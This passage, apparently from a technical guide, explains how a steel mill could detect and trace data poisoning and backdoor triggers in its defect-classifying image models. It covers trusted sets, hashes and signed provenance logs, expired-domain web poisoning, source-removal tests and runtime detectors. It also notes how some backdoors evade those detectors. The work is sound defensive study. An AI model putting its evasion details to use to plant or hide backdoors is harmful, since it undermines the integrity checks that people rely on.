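The test does this once with each dataset and flags the picture if the two lists have no label in common. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the picture shows an inclusion with a trigger.

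| Possible label | p-value with clean data | p-value with suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Scratch | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The list from the clean data contains only "inclusion" and the list from the suspect data contains only "scratch". They share no label, so the test flags the picture. If the two datasets were independent and each was exchangeable with the new picture, both lists would include the correct label with probability at least (1 − ε)². With ε = 0.05, the chance that the lists share no label would be at most 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

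Esfandiari and colleagues prove that an effective trigger attack always makes the two datasets distinguishable in this way, no matter how much computing power the attacker has. However, they define "effective" using the same p-values. The attacker's label must have a p-value below some level with the clean data, and must be the only label above that level with the poisoned data. The two lists therefore share no labels at that level, almost by definition. The proof doesn't cover attacks that change a model's answers without meeting this definition, or attacks that add new images instead of altering existing ones.

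The experiments poisoned images by adding a patch and changing the label, and ran the test on 500 poisoned and 500 clean images kept out of training. When 0.1% of the images in each training pass were poisoned, the test missed 2.2% to 2.4% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the clean ones. At 0.01%, it missed about 6% on CIFAR-10 and 27% to 44% on traffic signs, depending on the threshold. It missed 9% for a subtler attack that keeps the correct labels, with 3% false positives.

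In the patch experiments, the trusted set was a complete clean copy of the training data. A mill with such a copy could train its classifier on that instead. The test makes more sense for a collection that was once clean and may have changed since, though new steel grades would also make the two models disagree.

Esfandiari and colleagues say that nobody knows the minimum amount of clean data such a test needs, or whether some attacks are impossible to detect without any. However, the smallest possible p-value with n comparison pictures is, by definition, 1/(n + 1), so the test needs at least 19 pictures to rule out any label at a threshold of 0.05, and 99 at a threshold of 0.01. Training a reliable clean model would take many more.

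### Building a trusted set in a factory

Verifying an image means checking that the file is unaltered and that its label is correct. The safest way to get an unaltered file is supervised capture. An engineer marks a length of strip, watches the camera photograph it during normal production, and copies the file straight to a store that the training script cannot change. To check the label, someone then cuts out the marked piece and measures the defect's depth or looks at a cross-section under a microscope. Either can show whether the defect is a scratch or an inclusion without relying on the image.

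If the mill still has the steel from an older picture, an engineer can photograph it again and compare the two images. The comparison could reveal a faint alteration that no inspector would notice in the old picture alone. It requires the same camera and similar lighting, and the steel must not have rusted.

Having two inspectors label each picture independently costs less than cutting up steel, but it protects only against false labels. If both inspectors were as good as the labelling experts and their errors were fully independent, the chance of a false label among the 30 trusted pictures from the affected group would fall from 13% to about 1%.

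At 30 pictures for each camera and class, the mill would need 3,000, and verifying them one by one at five minutes each would take 250 hours. It could save work by keeping 30 verified pieces of steel for each class and photographing all 300 under every camera during maintenance stops. A piece lying still may look different from a moving strip, so the pictures for each camera and class should also include some from normal production. Rare defects may take months to collect, and until then one of these methods may flag a picture of a rare defect only because the trusted set has no examples of it.

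A new lamp over camera 7 would make the camera's 300 trusted pictures out of date. Every new picture would then differ from the trusted ones in the same way, and SCR detects such shared differences. The engineer should photograph the stored pieces again after any change to a lamp, lens or camera, which takes five hours at one minute per piece. For a new steel grade, the engineer would need to photograph new pieces.

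Slow changes, such as lens wear, are harder to notice. The engineer can compare the 300 trusted pictures from a camera with its latest 300, but with samples of that size, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a change in a feature only if the two cumulative distributions differ by about 0.11 or more at some point. Photographing the pieces again every few months would catch the changes the test misses.

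Every new picture should go through the same verification as the first ones before it joins the trusted set. If the mill added recent pictures only because the screening program did not flag them, any poison the program missed would enter the set, as with a sliding reference window. If the mill keeps the old sets with their dates, it can compare a picture from last March with trusted pictures taken under the lamp in use then.

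## What can provenance records prove about a training image?

Provenance records can prove that an image file has not changed since a given moment and show which camera, person or program supplied it. They cannot prove that the picture is genuine or that its label is correct. Within those limits, they are far more exact than statistical checks. If someone altered 500 of the steel mill's million pictures after the mill had recorded them, comparing the files with the records would find all 500 and flag no unaltered ones. The comparison would not find false labels that a labeller had entered in the ordinary way.

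### Hashes, signatures, logs and Content Credentials

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, always gives a 256-bit code, and changing a single pixel gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. If the mill hashes a picture today and gets the same code next year, the file has not changed. The mill must keep the codes out of reach of anyone who can edit the pictures, or an intruder could replace both a picture and its code.

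Anyone can calculate a file's hash, so a hash is not evidence of where the file came from. To establish that, the mill needs a digital signature. The signer uses a secret key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate from an organisation that both sides trust links the public key to a named person or device.

A signature doesn't reliably show when somebody signed. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) point out that unless a trusted timestamping service supplies the date, it comes from the signer's own clock, which an attacker may have changed. They add an append-only log, in which nobody can change or delete existing entries. The log preserves the order of entries, so nobody can insert a new image among last year's.

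Content Credentials are signed notes about a media file that can describe who or what made it and how people edited it. In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners recommend these credentials but warn that they don't show whether the content is "true".

| Record | Is the file unchanged? | Who supplied it? | Are the picture and label true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes, since somebody calculated the hash | No evidence | No evidence |
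| Digital signature | Yes, since signing, but the date needs other evidence | Somebody with the signer's key | No evidence |
| Append-only log | Yes, since the entry, if the entry includes a hash | Only if the entries are signed | No evidence |
| Content Credentials | Yes, since the last signed edit | Somebody with the signer's key | No evidence |

### One picture in a signed pipeline

Suppose camera 7 photographs an inclusion. By the time the mill next retrains its classifier, the log has five entries about the image.

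| Entry | Content | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash calculated in the camera, camera number, time | Upload program |
| 2 | Label "inclusion" and the hash of the picture it belongs to | Labeller A |
| 3 | Hash of a cropped copy, position of the crop, pointer to entry 1 | Cropping program |
| 4 | Hash of a smaller copy, its new size, pointer to entry 3 | Resizing program |
| 5 | Hashes and labels of all the pictures used for the new model | Training program |

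Entry 2 must cover the label as well as the picture. If the mill hashed only the image files, somebody could change 500 labels in the training list and every hash would still match. Stokes and colleagues therefore designed their system to cover data, labels, the training software and the finished model.

The pointers in entries 3 and 4 connect each copy to its original. An auditor can repeat the crop and see whether the result has the recorded hash. The NSA and its partners recommend a new entry for every lasting change of this kind. Random crops that the training program makes and discards don't need one.

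Before training starts, a program checks the signatures, recalculates the hashes and confirms that every training image has an entry. This closes a gap described in *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022), where an attacker breaks into a server after a screening program has approved the images but before training begins. If the database fails its certificate check, the guidance recommends stopping training and auditing the whole database. A mismatched hash doesn't prove there was an attack, because a faulty disk can also damage a file.

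Hashing the images takes little storage or time. A million SHA-256 hashes take up 32 megabytes, and if each image is two megabytes, a program that reads 500 megabytes a second can check the collection in a little over an hour. Stokes and colleagues allow either one hash for a whole dataset or separate hashes for its parts. The mill should hash each image separately, because with a single hash it could detect a change but not tell which of the million files had changed. Managing the keys is probably more work, because every camera, labeller and script needs its own key, and somebody has to replace the keys when staff leave or equipment breaks.

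### What passes every check

Even in a signed pipeline, provenance records can't show whether someone tampered with a scene before it was recorded. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a factory that releases a chemical next to a pollution sensor when the air is otherwise clean. The sensor's readings and their provenance records are genuine, but a model trained on them may learn that the chemical is harmless. At the mill, someone could mark the steel before it reaches camera 7, and the image would still get a valid hash and signature.

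A dishonest labeller's false labels also pass the provenance check, because the labeller signs them with a valid key. Once somebody finds one false label, the mill can use its signature to list everything else signed with that key. As in the earlier investigation of a drift alarm, the signature doesn't prove who was using the account.

If an attacker controls the program that signs uploads, altered pictures can get valid signatures. Some sensors sign with a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences no other device can reproduce. That prevents another device from imitating the sensor, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls the sensor itself. When the mill discovers a break-in, it should cancel the key and treat every picture signed since it happened as unverified. If the mill can date the break-in, the log's order shows which entries came before it.

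Hash checks also miss poison that was present before the first hash. A mill might buy 20,000 labelled pictures from another plant and hash them on arrival. It can then prove that nobody at the mill has altered them, but the hashes are no evidence of what happened at the other plant.

Stokes and colleagues present hashing as a way to prevent poisoning, and contrast it with statistical detectors, which raise false alarms and miss attacks. This is a fair contrast for changes made after signing, but for the four cases above, the mill still needs the second labelling, screening and trusted sets described earlier.

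### Web images that change after somebody lists them

Many large public image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions or labels, because storage costs, privacy or copyright prevent the curators from distributing the pictures. Users download the pictures, sometimes years later. By then the domain behind an address may have expired, and its next owner can put a different picture there. The user then receives a picture that the curator never saw, paired with the original caption or label.

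Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined 13 collections and found that between 0.09% and 6.48% of the images in each were on expired domains. Older collections generally had a larger share. Even COYO-700M had images on expired domains on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

They also checked two of the collections for signs that somebody had already exploited this weakness. In one, a single domain had changed hands and was returning advertisements instead of the original pictures. They found nothing malicious in the other.

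The curator can guard against tampering by recording a SHA-256 hash of each image when collecting it. The user's download program then hashes each image it receives and discards any that don't match the recorded hash. This works only if the curator records the hash before any tampering.

The hash check also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress their images. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million images downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the pictures that users could still download. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more. But an attacker can make a poisoned picture that matches the original's perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider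 them a real defence.

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six collections began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, and four collections from LAION, a non-profit that publishes lists of captioned web images. The researchers also added an option to check images against their hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they observed. Three collections published after the paper first appeared still did not include hashes.

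Published hashes may go unchecked. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset checked the hashes. One of those two did so only if the user ran a separate program.

A mill that wants public images of steel should prefer a dataset distributed as complete files with published hashes. It should also check whether its own training list identifies images only by their location on a server. If so, anyone who can replace a file there can change what the model learns without editing the list.

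### Testing one source at a time

Source records can also help to find poison that no hash check would catch. An attacker usually controls only some of the sources, such as one sensor or one user account. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues group the training data by source and test whether the model improves without each group:

1. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another without the group under test.
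2. Compare their accuracy on a trusted set.
3. If the model without the group is more accurate, remove the group from the training data.
4. Repeat for the next group.

One experiment used artificial data with two classes, ten honest devices and two compromised ones. Without a defence, the poison reduced accuracy by about 20%. The method needed at least 120 trusted examples to improve on having no defence, and with 280 it did almost as well as a model trained without the poison. An older method that judges examples one at a time did poorly even with larger trusted sets. Results were similar when the task was to tell handwritten fours from zeros.

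The method can also reduce accuracy by removing groups of unpoisoned data. With 50 examples per device, it lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4% when a tenth of the devices were compromised, but raised it from 50% to 83% when half were. In a similar experiment with 100 examples per device, however, it stopped helping once half of the devices were compromised. The experiments don't show clearly how much poisoned data it takes to make the method fail.

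In their 2018 paper, Baracaldo and colleagues added a step to reduce false alarms. They measured how much accuracy changed when they left out a group of verified examples, and repeated this 20 times. They removed an untrusted group only if leaving it out improved accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. With this threshold, the method generally improved the classifier even when 70% of the data was poisoned. But if the changes follow a bell curve, about 16 of every 100 honest groups would still exceed the threshold.

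When there are many groups, a single one may have too little effect to measure. The recommended approach in that case is to train on 10 to 20 randomly chosen groups, with and without the group being tested, and to average several of these comparisons.

#### When nobody has verified any data

Without a trusted set, the program divides each source's data between training and evaluation. When it tests a source, it must remove that source's data from both parts, because a model that repeats the source's errors would score higher on false examples left in the evaluation part. In a small simulation in the 2017 paper, removing the poisoned data only from the training part lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the poisoned data looked useful. Removing it from both parts raised the accuracy to 93%.

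This version tolerates less poison. In the 2018 experiments, it helped only when less than a quarter of the data was poisoned. Two compromised sources can also hide each other, because the second one's false examples remain in the evaluation part while the program tests the first. In one simulation, removing a poisoned device lowered the measured accuracy from 89% to 78% for this reason. Baracaldo and colleagues recommend testing the remaining sources again whenever the program finds a bad one. With 100 sources, that could take up to about 10,000 comparisons instead of 100.

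Testing again doesn't help if the poison is spread evenly across all the sources. If each of 100 groups contained five of the mill's 500 poisoned pictures, leaving out one group would remove 1% of the poison and 1% of the clean pictures, and accuracy would hardly change.

#### Which groups would work at the mill?

Grouping images by camera and class would be a mistake here, although it helps a drift monitor by raising the poison rate within a group. A model trained without any of camera 7's scratch images would be worse at recognising those scratches, even if all the images were clean. Grouping by labeller and week is better because other groups contain similar images.

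Overall accuracy would be too coarse a measure. If one labeller's false labels made the model misread a tenth of camera 7's inclusions, that would affect only three pictures in a trusted set of 3,000. The mill would have to compare accuracy separately for each camera and class, which would require many more trusted pictures of each kind.

A backdoor would probably escape even then, because both papers measure poisoning by the accuracy it costs.

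### From one wrong answer back to the training images

After a poisoned model makes a suspicious mistake, Shan and colleagues' program starts with the misread picture and searches for the training images that caused the error. It groups the training images by their effect on the model's parameters, then uses a fast approximation of retraining to estimate how the model would behave without a given group. If the model would still make the same mistake, that group probably didn't cause it, and the program sets it aside. The program divides the remaining images into new groups and repeats the test until only the images responsible for the error are left.

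They tested this on three kinds of poisoning with false labels and three with correct labels, using images and malware. In every case, more than 98.4% of the examples the program identified were poisoned, and it found more than 96.8% of the poisoned examples. At those rates, it would identify about 492 pictures at the mill, 484 of them poisoned. The screening methods described earlier would flag tens of thousands. But the comparison favors the tracing program because it starts from a known error. Its precision might also be lower with so little poison in so large a collection.

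Shan and colleagues put precision first because a false positive could lead to a false accusation. They also tried influence functions, an established way to estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's answer. On a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10, less than 69% of the images this method identified were poisoned. On ImageNet, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

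The tracing program needs the exact picture that the model misread, the model itself and its complete training set. A mill that deletes old models or overwrites its training set after each update could not use it. The program also assumes that at most half of the training data is poisoned. It explains only the error under investigation, so a second, unrelated backdoor would remain in the model.

The result is a list of training images, and the mill needs its provenance log to learn where they came from. If all 484 poisoned images came through one labeller's account, the mill can investigate that account next. If they had different labellers but passed through the same cropping program, that program is the more likely source.

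Later work extends tracing to models that several organisations train together. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model, so an investigator cannot examine the images directly. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, instead trace a misclassified input to the participants responsible. They prove that their method can separate honest from malicious participants under a formal definition of poisoning, and report that it worked on five benchmark datasets. *UTrace* (2024) addresses a similar problem in private collaborative learning. Abomakhleb and colleagues (2026), in *PIFC-CLD*, trace poisoned images by clustering their features.

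### What the official guidance recommends

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners covers most of the pipeline described above. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only database of data changes, hashes for data in storage and in transit, and a signature from whoever makes each revision. They prefer signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers, which is sensible because a plant may need these records for decades.

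An organisation may have to delete old material, which seems to conflict with an append-only record. The mill can avoid the conflict by deleting the picture but keeping its hash and log entry. It could then still recognise the file if a copy turned up elsewhere.

For listed web images, the agencies adopt the hash checks that Carlini and colleagues proposed, and also recommend that curators periodically download the images again to check for changes. Data gathered by crawling the web has no approved original to hash, so the agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They advise organisations that can't vet such data not to use it for now.

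They also advise buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free from *known* compromised material. A supplier that has never looked for poison could truthfully sign such a certificate. A mill would learn more by asking how the supplier checked the data and what it found.

The agencies write that it is impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering bad data out of the training sets of large general-purpose models, and they call the task "a best-effort endeavor".

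### Old archives without records

Many plants have years of pictures that nobody ever hashed or signed. Hashing them today would let a plant detect later changes, but not earlier ones. Signing the whole archive would only certify its present state, including any poison.

The mill should still hash the archive, because the hashes can narrow later investigations. Suppose it hashes every picture and label on 1 March, and an engineer finds a false label in June. If that label still matches its March hash, the error was already there on 1 March, and the engineer can rule out anyone who first got access after that date.

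Old backups can extend the record into the past. If the mill has a backup from January 2024, a program can hash its files and compare the hashes with those of today's files. Matching hashes show that two copies are identical, so the comparison would reveal any picture altered since the backup. If the 500 poisoned pictures were altered in that period and nothing else changed, it would find exactly those 500. Copies the mill sent to customers or equipment suppliers could serve the same purpose, and are harder for somebody inside the mill to alter.

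This comparison is less useful if the mill has converted its archive to another format, because every hash will then differ. If the old conversion software still runs and gives the same output each time, the engineer can convert the backup the same way and compare the results. Otherwise the engineer has to compare the pictures themselves, and a faint alteration may be hard to distinguish from compression effects.

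Missing details are easier to restore than missing proof. The guidance recommends filling gaps in the records from reference data and trusted outside sources. For example, shift schedules may indicate who labelled pictures in a given week, and production logs may indicate which steel was on the line. The mill should mark such details as reconstructed, because someone other than the scheduled worker may have entered a particular label.

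An archive with no backups remains an untrusted source, but the mill may not need it forever. If its ten cameras together add 60,000 pictures a month with records from the moment of capture, those pictures will make up more than half of the collection after 17 months. The engineers can then train one classifier with the archive's million pictures and one without, and compare the two on the trusted set. If the one trained without the archive does as well on every class, including the rare defects, the mill can stop training on the archive.

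## Can poisoning be noticed once the model is in use?

Monitoring a model in use can reveal poisoning that causes recurring mistakes, but not a backdoor whose trigger has yet to appear. Label poisoning can make a model misclassify ordinary images, so people who check enough of its predictions will notice the errors. A backdoored model's inputs and predictions look normal until an image contains the trigger. Some checks can then flag that image, but they also flag many harmless ones.

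### Why a dormant backdoor is so hard to notice

Poisoning can show in a model's answers but not in the live pictures it receives, which contain no information about what entered the training set. The answers reveal it only if the model receives the kinds of picture that the poisoning affects. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong trained models to misclassify pictures containing ordinary objects such as sunglasses or a tennis ball. The models' accuracy on other pictures fell by less than 2%.

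Even after the trigger starts to appear, a drift monitor will probably miss it. Suppose the mill has sped up its line and now classifies 10,000 pictures a day, five times as many as before. If one picture a day contains the trigger, then by the dilution formula the monitor would need a window of about 370 million pictures to detect it, or about a century of production. The absence of drift alarms is therefore no evidence that the model is clean.

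### Estimating the error rate from a few true labels

If the classifier has learned from false labels to call some inclusions scratches, it makes that mistake on ordinary steel every day. To count such mistakes, someone has to determine the correct label for some of the pictures, which is slow.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce this work by combining a few labels from people with many from a second model. The program counts how often the classifier disagrees with the second model on a large batch of pictures. Some of these apparent errors are the second model's own mistakes, so people also label a small random sample, and the program uses it to correct the count:

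estimated error rate = apparent rate in the batch + (real rate in the sample − apparent rate in the sample).

Suppose the two models disagree on 90 of 1,500 pictures, an apparent error rate of 6%. People label another 100 pictures and find that the classifier got 10 wrong, while the second model disagreed with it on 7. The second model understates the error rate by three percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 9%. The full method also gives the second model's labels less weight if they have matched real errors poorly in recent data.

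The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the normal rate by more than a chosen tolerance. If the average never exceeds the normal rate by that much, the chance of the monitor ever raising an alarm stays below a limit that the engineer sets. This guarantee holds however bad the second model is, provided that people's labels are correct and the pictures they label are a random sample. It limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor will detect a real problem.

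The average since the start responds slowly to late changes. After 50 weeks at an error rate of 5%, one week at 10% raises it to only 5.1%. The mill should therefore restart the monitor whenever it installs a new model, which is when new poison takes effect.

How the mill measures the normal rate matters even more. If engineers measure it on a newly installed model that is already poisoned, the extra errors become part of the baseline and never cause an alarm. They should use the previous model's rate on verified pictures, or a fixed limit based on how many missed defects the mill can accept.

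Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added corruption. They gradually increased the random noise in the pictures, and at each time step the monitor received one picture with a true label and 15 without. The average error rate crossed the safe limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor without any true labels never raised an alarm during the test.

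The second model shortened the delay by about a fifth, a useful but modest improvement. The engineers' limit on false alarms was also loose, at 25% over the monitor's whole life. The experiment used natural corruption instead of poison, and noise affects pictures of every class, whereas label poisoning may affect only one class from one camera.

### How many parts would the mill have to relabel?

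Suppose the classifier normally misses 5% of inclusions, and one picture in ten shows an inclusion. Each week, inspectors relabel randomly chosen parts without seeing the classifier's answers. The table shows how many parts they need to relabel for about an 80% chance of an alarm in any one week, with a 1% chance of a false alarm.

| Share of inclusions missed rises from 5% to | Inclusions to check | Parts to relabel | Hours at one minute each |
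|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,400 | 14,000 | 230 |
| 10% | 270 | 2,700 | 45 |
| 15% | 80 | 800 | 13 |

In the middle row, the mill would raise an alarm if the classifier missed at least 23 of the 270 inclusions. If 45 hours a week is too much, inspectors can spread the same work over four weeks, but they would find the problem later.

These figures assume the problem affects inclusions from all ten cameras. If only camera 7's miss rate doubles, the miss rate for all inclusions rises from 5% to 5.5%. Detecting that rise takes about 20,000 inclusions, which the line would need nearly three weeks to photograph. Checking each camera separately takes 270 inclusions per camera, which means relabelling 27,000 parts in all.

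A second model can reduce the number of parts to relabel. Let p be the share of all pictures in which the classifier really misses an inclusion, and q the share in which it appears to, judging by the second model. With n relabelled pictures and N others, the variance of the corrected estimate is

q(1 − q)/N + [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) − 2γ]/n,

where γ is the covariance, which is high when real and apparent misses tend to occur in the same pictures. With people's labels alone, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. In the middle row, p is 1%. If q is also 1% and the second model identifies 80% of the real misses, γ is 0.0079, and about 1,100 relabelled parts give the same precision as 2,700 without the second model. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the false-alarm guarantee requires wider safety margins when the program uses the second model's labels.

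If the second model learned from the same false labels, it may make the same mistakes as the classifier. The estimate would still be right on average, but the second model would no longer save any work. The mill should either train the second model on data from before the suspected poisoning or get one from elsewhere.

### Altering a picture to see whether the answer changes

Error monitoring can't detect a backdoor until the relabelled sample includes pictures with the trigger. If one such picture arrives each day, inspectors who relabel 2,700 of the week's 70,000 pictures have about a 24% chance of including at least one. Anomaly screening examines every live picture, not just a sample.

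Many methods for live pictures look for answers that stay unusually stable when the picture is altered, much as RPP screens training images by adding noise. STRIP, an early example from 2019, blends the live picture with randomly chosen clean ones and measures how much the model's answers vary, as explained in *TimeGuard* (2026), which adapts the method to forecasts. Suppose STRIP blends a picture of a scratch with ten others. If the model calls four of the results scratches, three pits and three inclusions, the picture seems normal, but if it calls all ten scratches, the picture is suspicious.

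SCALE-UP, from 2023, multiplies the picture's pixel values by several factors and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. It doesn't need other pictures. IBD-PSC, from 2024, changes some of the model's parameters instead of the picture.

Lin and colleagues re-tested STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC on CIFAR-10 training images, with one class twice as large as the others. For the BadNets patch, STRIP detected 90.2% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. SCALE-UP detected 95.8% but wrongly flagged 44%, while IBD-PSC detected 95.3% and wrongly flagged 6.8%. STRIP detected only 10.5% of the warped WaNet images and none of the Narcissus images.

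A newer method adds a layer to the network that suppresses backdoor features. An image is suspicious if the model's prediction changes when the layer is active. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) reports an average detection rate of 99.68% and a false-positive rate of 5.52%, with little extra computation.

Object detectors need their own version of these tests. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) measures how much a detector's output varies when the background changes and when the foreground does. Output that varies unusually little with the background but a lot with the foreground suggests a trigger.

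### Looking at the model's attention

In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examine how the model processes a picture, so they don't need altered copies. Their method works on vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into small squares. Each layer has several "attention heads", and each head gives every square a weight.

On a clean picture, different heads usually give high weights to different squares. A visible patch can make nearly all of them give high weights to the same area, so the first score measures how similar the heads' weights are. A faint pattern across the whole picture makes some heads concentrate their weight on a few squares while others spread it widely, and the second score measures this difference. The program takes each score's highest value across the layers and flags the picture if either is more than three standard deviations above the average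 for a set of clean pictures.

The next table compares DetectViT with four other methods on BadViT and TrojViT, two backdoors in image classifiers. A range in a cell covers both backdoors. The last column applies the false-positive rates to a line that classifies 10,000 pictures a day.

| Method | What it does | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per picture | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
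| TeCo | Blurs and degrades the picture | 55–78% | 52–62% | 2.5–4.3 | 5,200–6,200 |
| SCALE-UP | Multiplies pixel values | 85–89% | 31–42% | 0.03 | 3,100–4,200 |
| PatchProc | Alters the picture square by square | 88–91% | 18–21% | 0.7 | 1,800–2,100 |
| BackdoorIDS | Hides more and more of the picture | 5–81% | 10–11% | 0.2 | 970–1,080 |
| DetectViT | Compares attention heads | 91–100% | 1.6–5.9% | 0.01 | 160–590 |

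DetectViT's developers ran the comparison, and the two backdoors were designed for the kind of network it examines. Even so, the difference in false alarms is large. At one minute per picture, checking 160 flagged pictures would take under three hours, while checking 4,200 would take 70. If one picture a day contains the trigger, at least 159 in every 160 flagged pictures are still clean.

The three-standard-deviation rule should produce a false-positive rate of at most about 0.3% on clean pictures similar to those used to set the thresholds. The actual rates were higher, partly because Huang and colleagues set the thresholds with 128 wildlife photographs. When they used photographs of food, the rates for BadViT and TrojViT rose to 9.4% and 11.8%. A mill should set the thresholds with its own verified pictures of steel and reset them after changing a lamp.

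The mill could also wait for two flags in a row, since a mark on the steel or a dirty lens may appear in consecutive pictures. Abbasi and colleagues describe similar comparisons across video frames for object detectors. With a false-positive rate of 1.6% and independent errors, false alarms would fall from 160 to two or three a day. But errors on a blurred stretch of steel are not independent, and the rule would miss a trigger that appears in only one picture.

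DetectViT works only on a particular kind of vision transformer and cannot detect triggers that are natural features of a picture. Huang and colleagues also tested it against attackers who knew about its scores. Avoiding detection usually made the backdoor much less effective, but in an image-captioning test, one backdoor escaped detection entirely and still worked 35% of the time, down from 99% before it was changed to avoid detection.

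### Comparing the model with other evidence

A mill that keeps its old models can run one alongside the current model. If the old model's training data predates the poisoning, the two models' predictions should differ when a trigger appears, even if the trigger is a natural feature. This is similar to, but simpler than, the test by Esfandiari and colleagues, which compares models trained on clean and suspect data.

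Comparing the new model with the old one can also reveal label poisoning. Camera 7 on the faster line photographs about 100 inclusions a day. If the new model classifies a tenth of them as scratches, the two models will disagree about ten more times a day, always in the same way and on pictures from the same camera. Engineers could look for this pattern in stored pictures before they install the new model.

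Two unpoisoned models also disagree on some images. At an assumed rate of 3%, they would disagree 300 times a day, in many cases probably about borderline defects or steel grades that the old model has never seen. Counting the disagreements by camera and by the pair of labels given would make an unusual group easier to notice. If both models were trained on the poisoned data, they may agree on the wrong label.

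A second sensor doesn't share the classifier's training data. For example, a laser that measures surface height can detect a deep pit even if a mark beside it makes the classifier classify the steel as sound. It would be less useful for a defect level with the surface.

Later quality checks can also reveal the error. If a customer finds a pit in steel that the classifier passed, the mill can look up the stored picture and investigate. This may take months, and it works only if the mill can match each piece of steel to its pictures. A search in October 2026 found no published experiment that used old models or second sensors in this way to detect poisoning, so their detection rates are unknown.

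Ordinary objects can act as triggers, so a glove or tool left in view could activate a backdoor by accident and expose it before an attacker uses it.

### What to do after finding a trigger

After a suspicious picture is found, identifying the trigger takes a further step. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a program called TRIM that divides a picture into regions and replaces them one at a time with plausible background. If the classifier's answer changes, the replaced region may contain a trigger. TRIM stores an embedding of that region to recognise similar ones in later pictures.

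TRIM also repairs the picture and classifies it again, which in the best case reduced a backdoor's success rate to 1.16%. Automatic repair would be dangerous at a steel mill, though, because the program could erase a real defect and pass the steel. TRIM avoids replacing large regions because they probably show the main object, but a scratch is small, and removing it changes the classification just as removing a backdoor trigger does. A mill should use TRIM only to suggest regions for a person to examine.

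Once engineers know what the trigger looks like, they can search the stored live pictures for it to find steel the model may have misgraded. They can also search the training set, which may identify the poisoned pictures, and then check the provenance log to see who supplied them. Comparing small regions should work better than comparing whole pictures, since a small mark barely affects the embedding of a whole picture.

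Searching the training pictures for the trigger can fail even when engineers know exactly what the trigger is. In the attacks by Dao and colleagues, the poisoned pictures were slightly altered but did not contain the object that later activated the backdoor. In such a case, the mill would need to trace the wrong answer back to the training data.

Meanwhile, the mill can have a person grade pictures that contain the trigger and return to an older model. That model must have been trained before the first poisoned picture arrived, not just before the first wrong answer. If the first poisoned picture arrived in March and the backdoor first activated in September, a model trained in June may contain the same backdoor. The February model would be safer, but people would have to grade any steel introduced since then.

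After removing the poisoned pictures, engineers should retrain from scratch or from a network trained before those pictures were added. Huang and colleagues note that backdoors in a ready-made network can survive further training. Engineers can then test the new model by adding the known trigger to verified pictures and comparing its answers with those for the originals. If none of 300 altered pictures activates the backdoor, its success rate on similar pictures is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If the trigger is a physical object, engineers should also test it under the mill's own cameras, because its appearance changes with distance and light.
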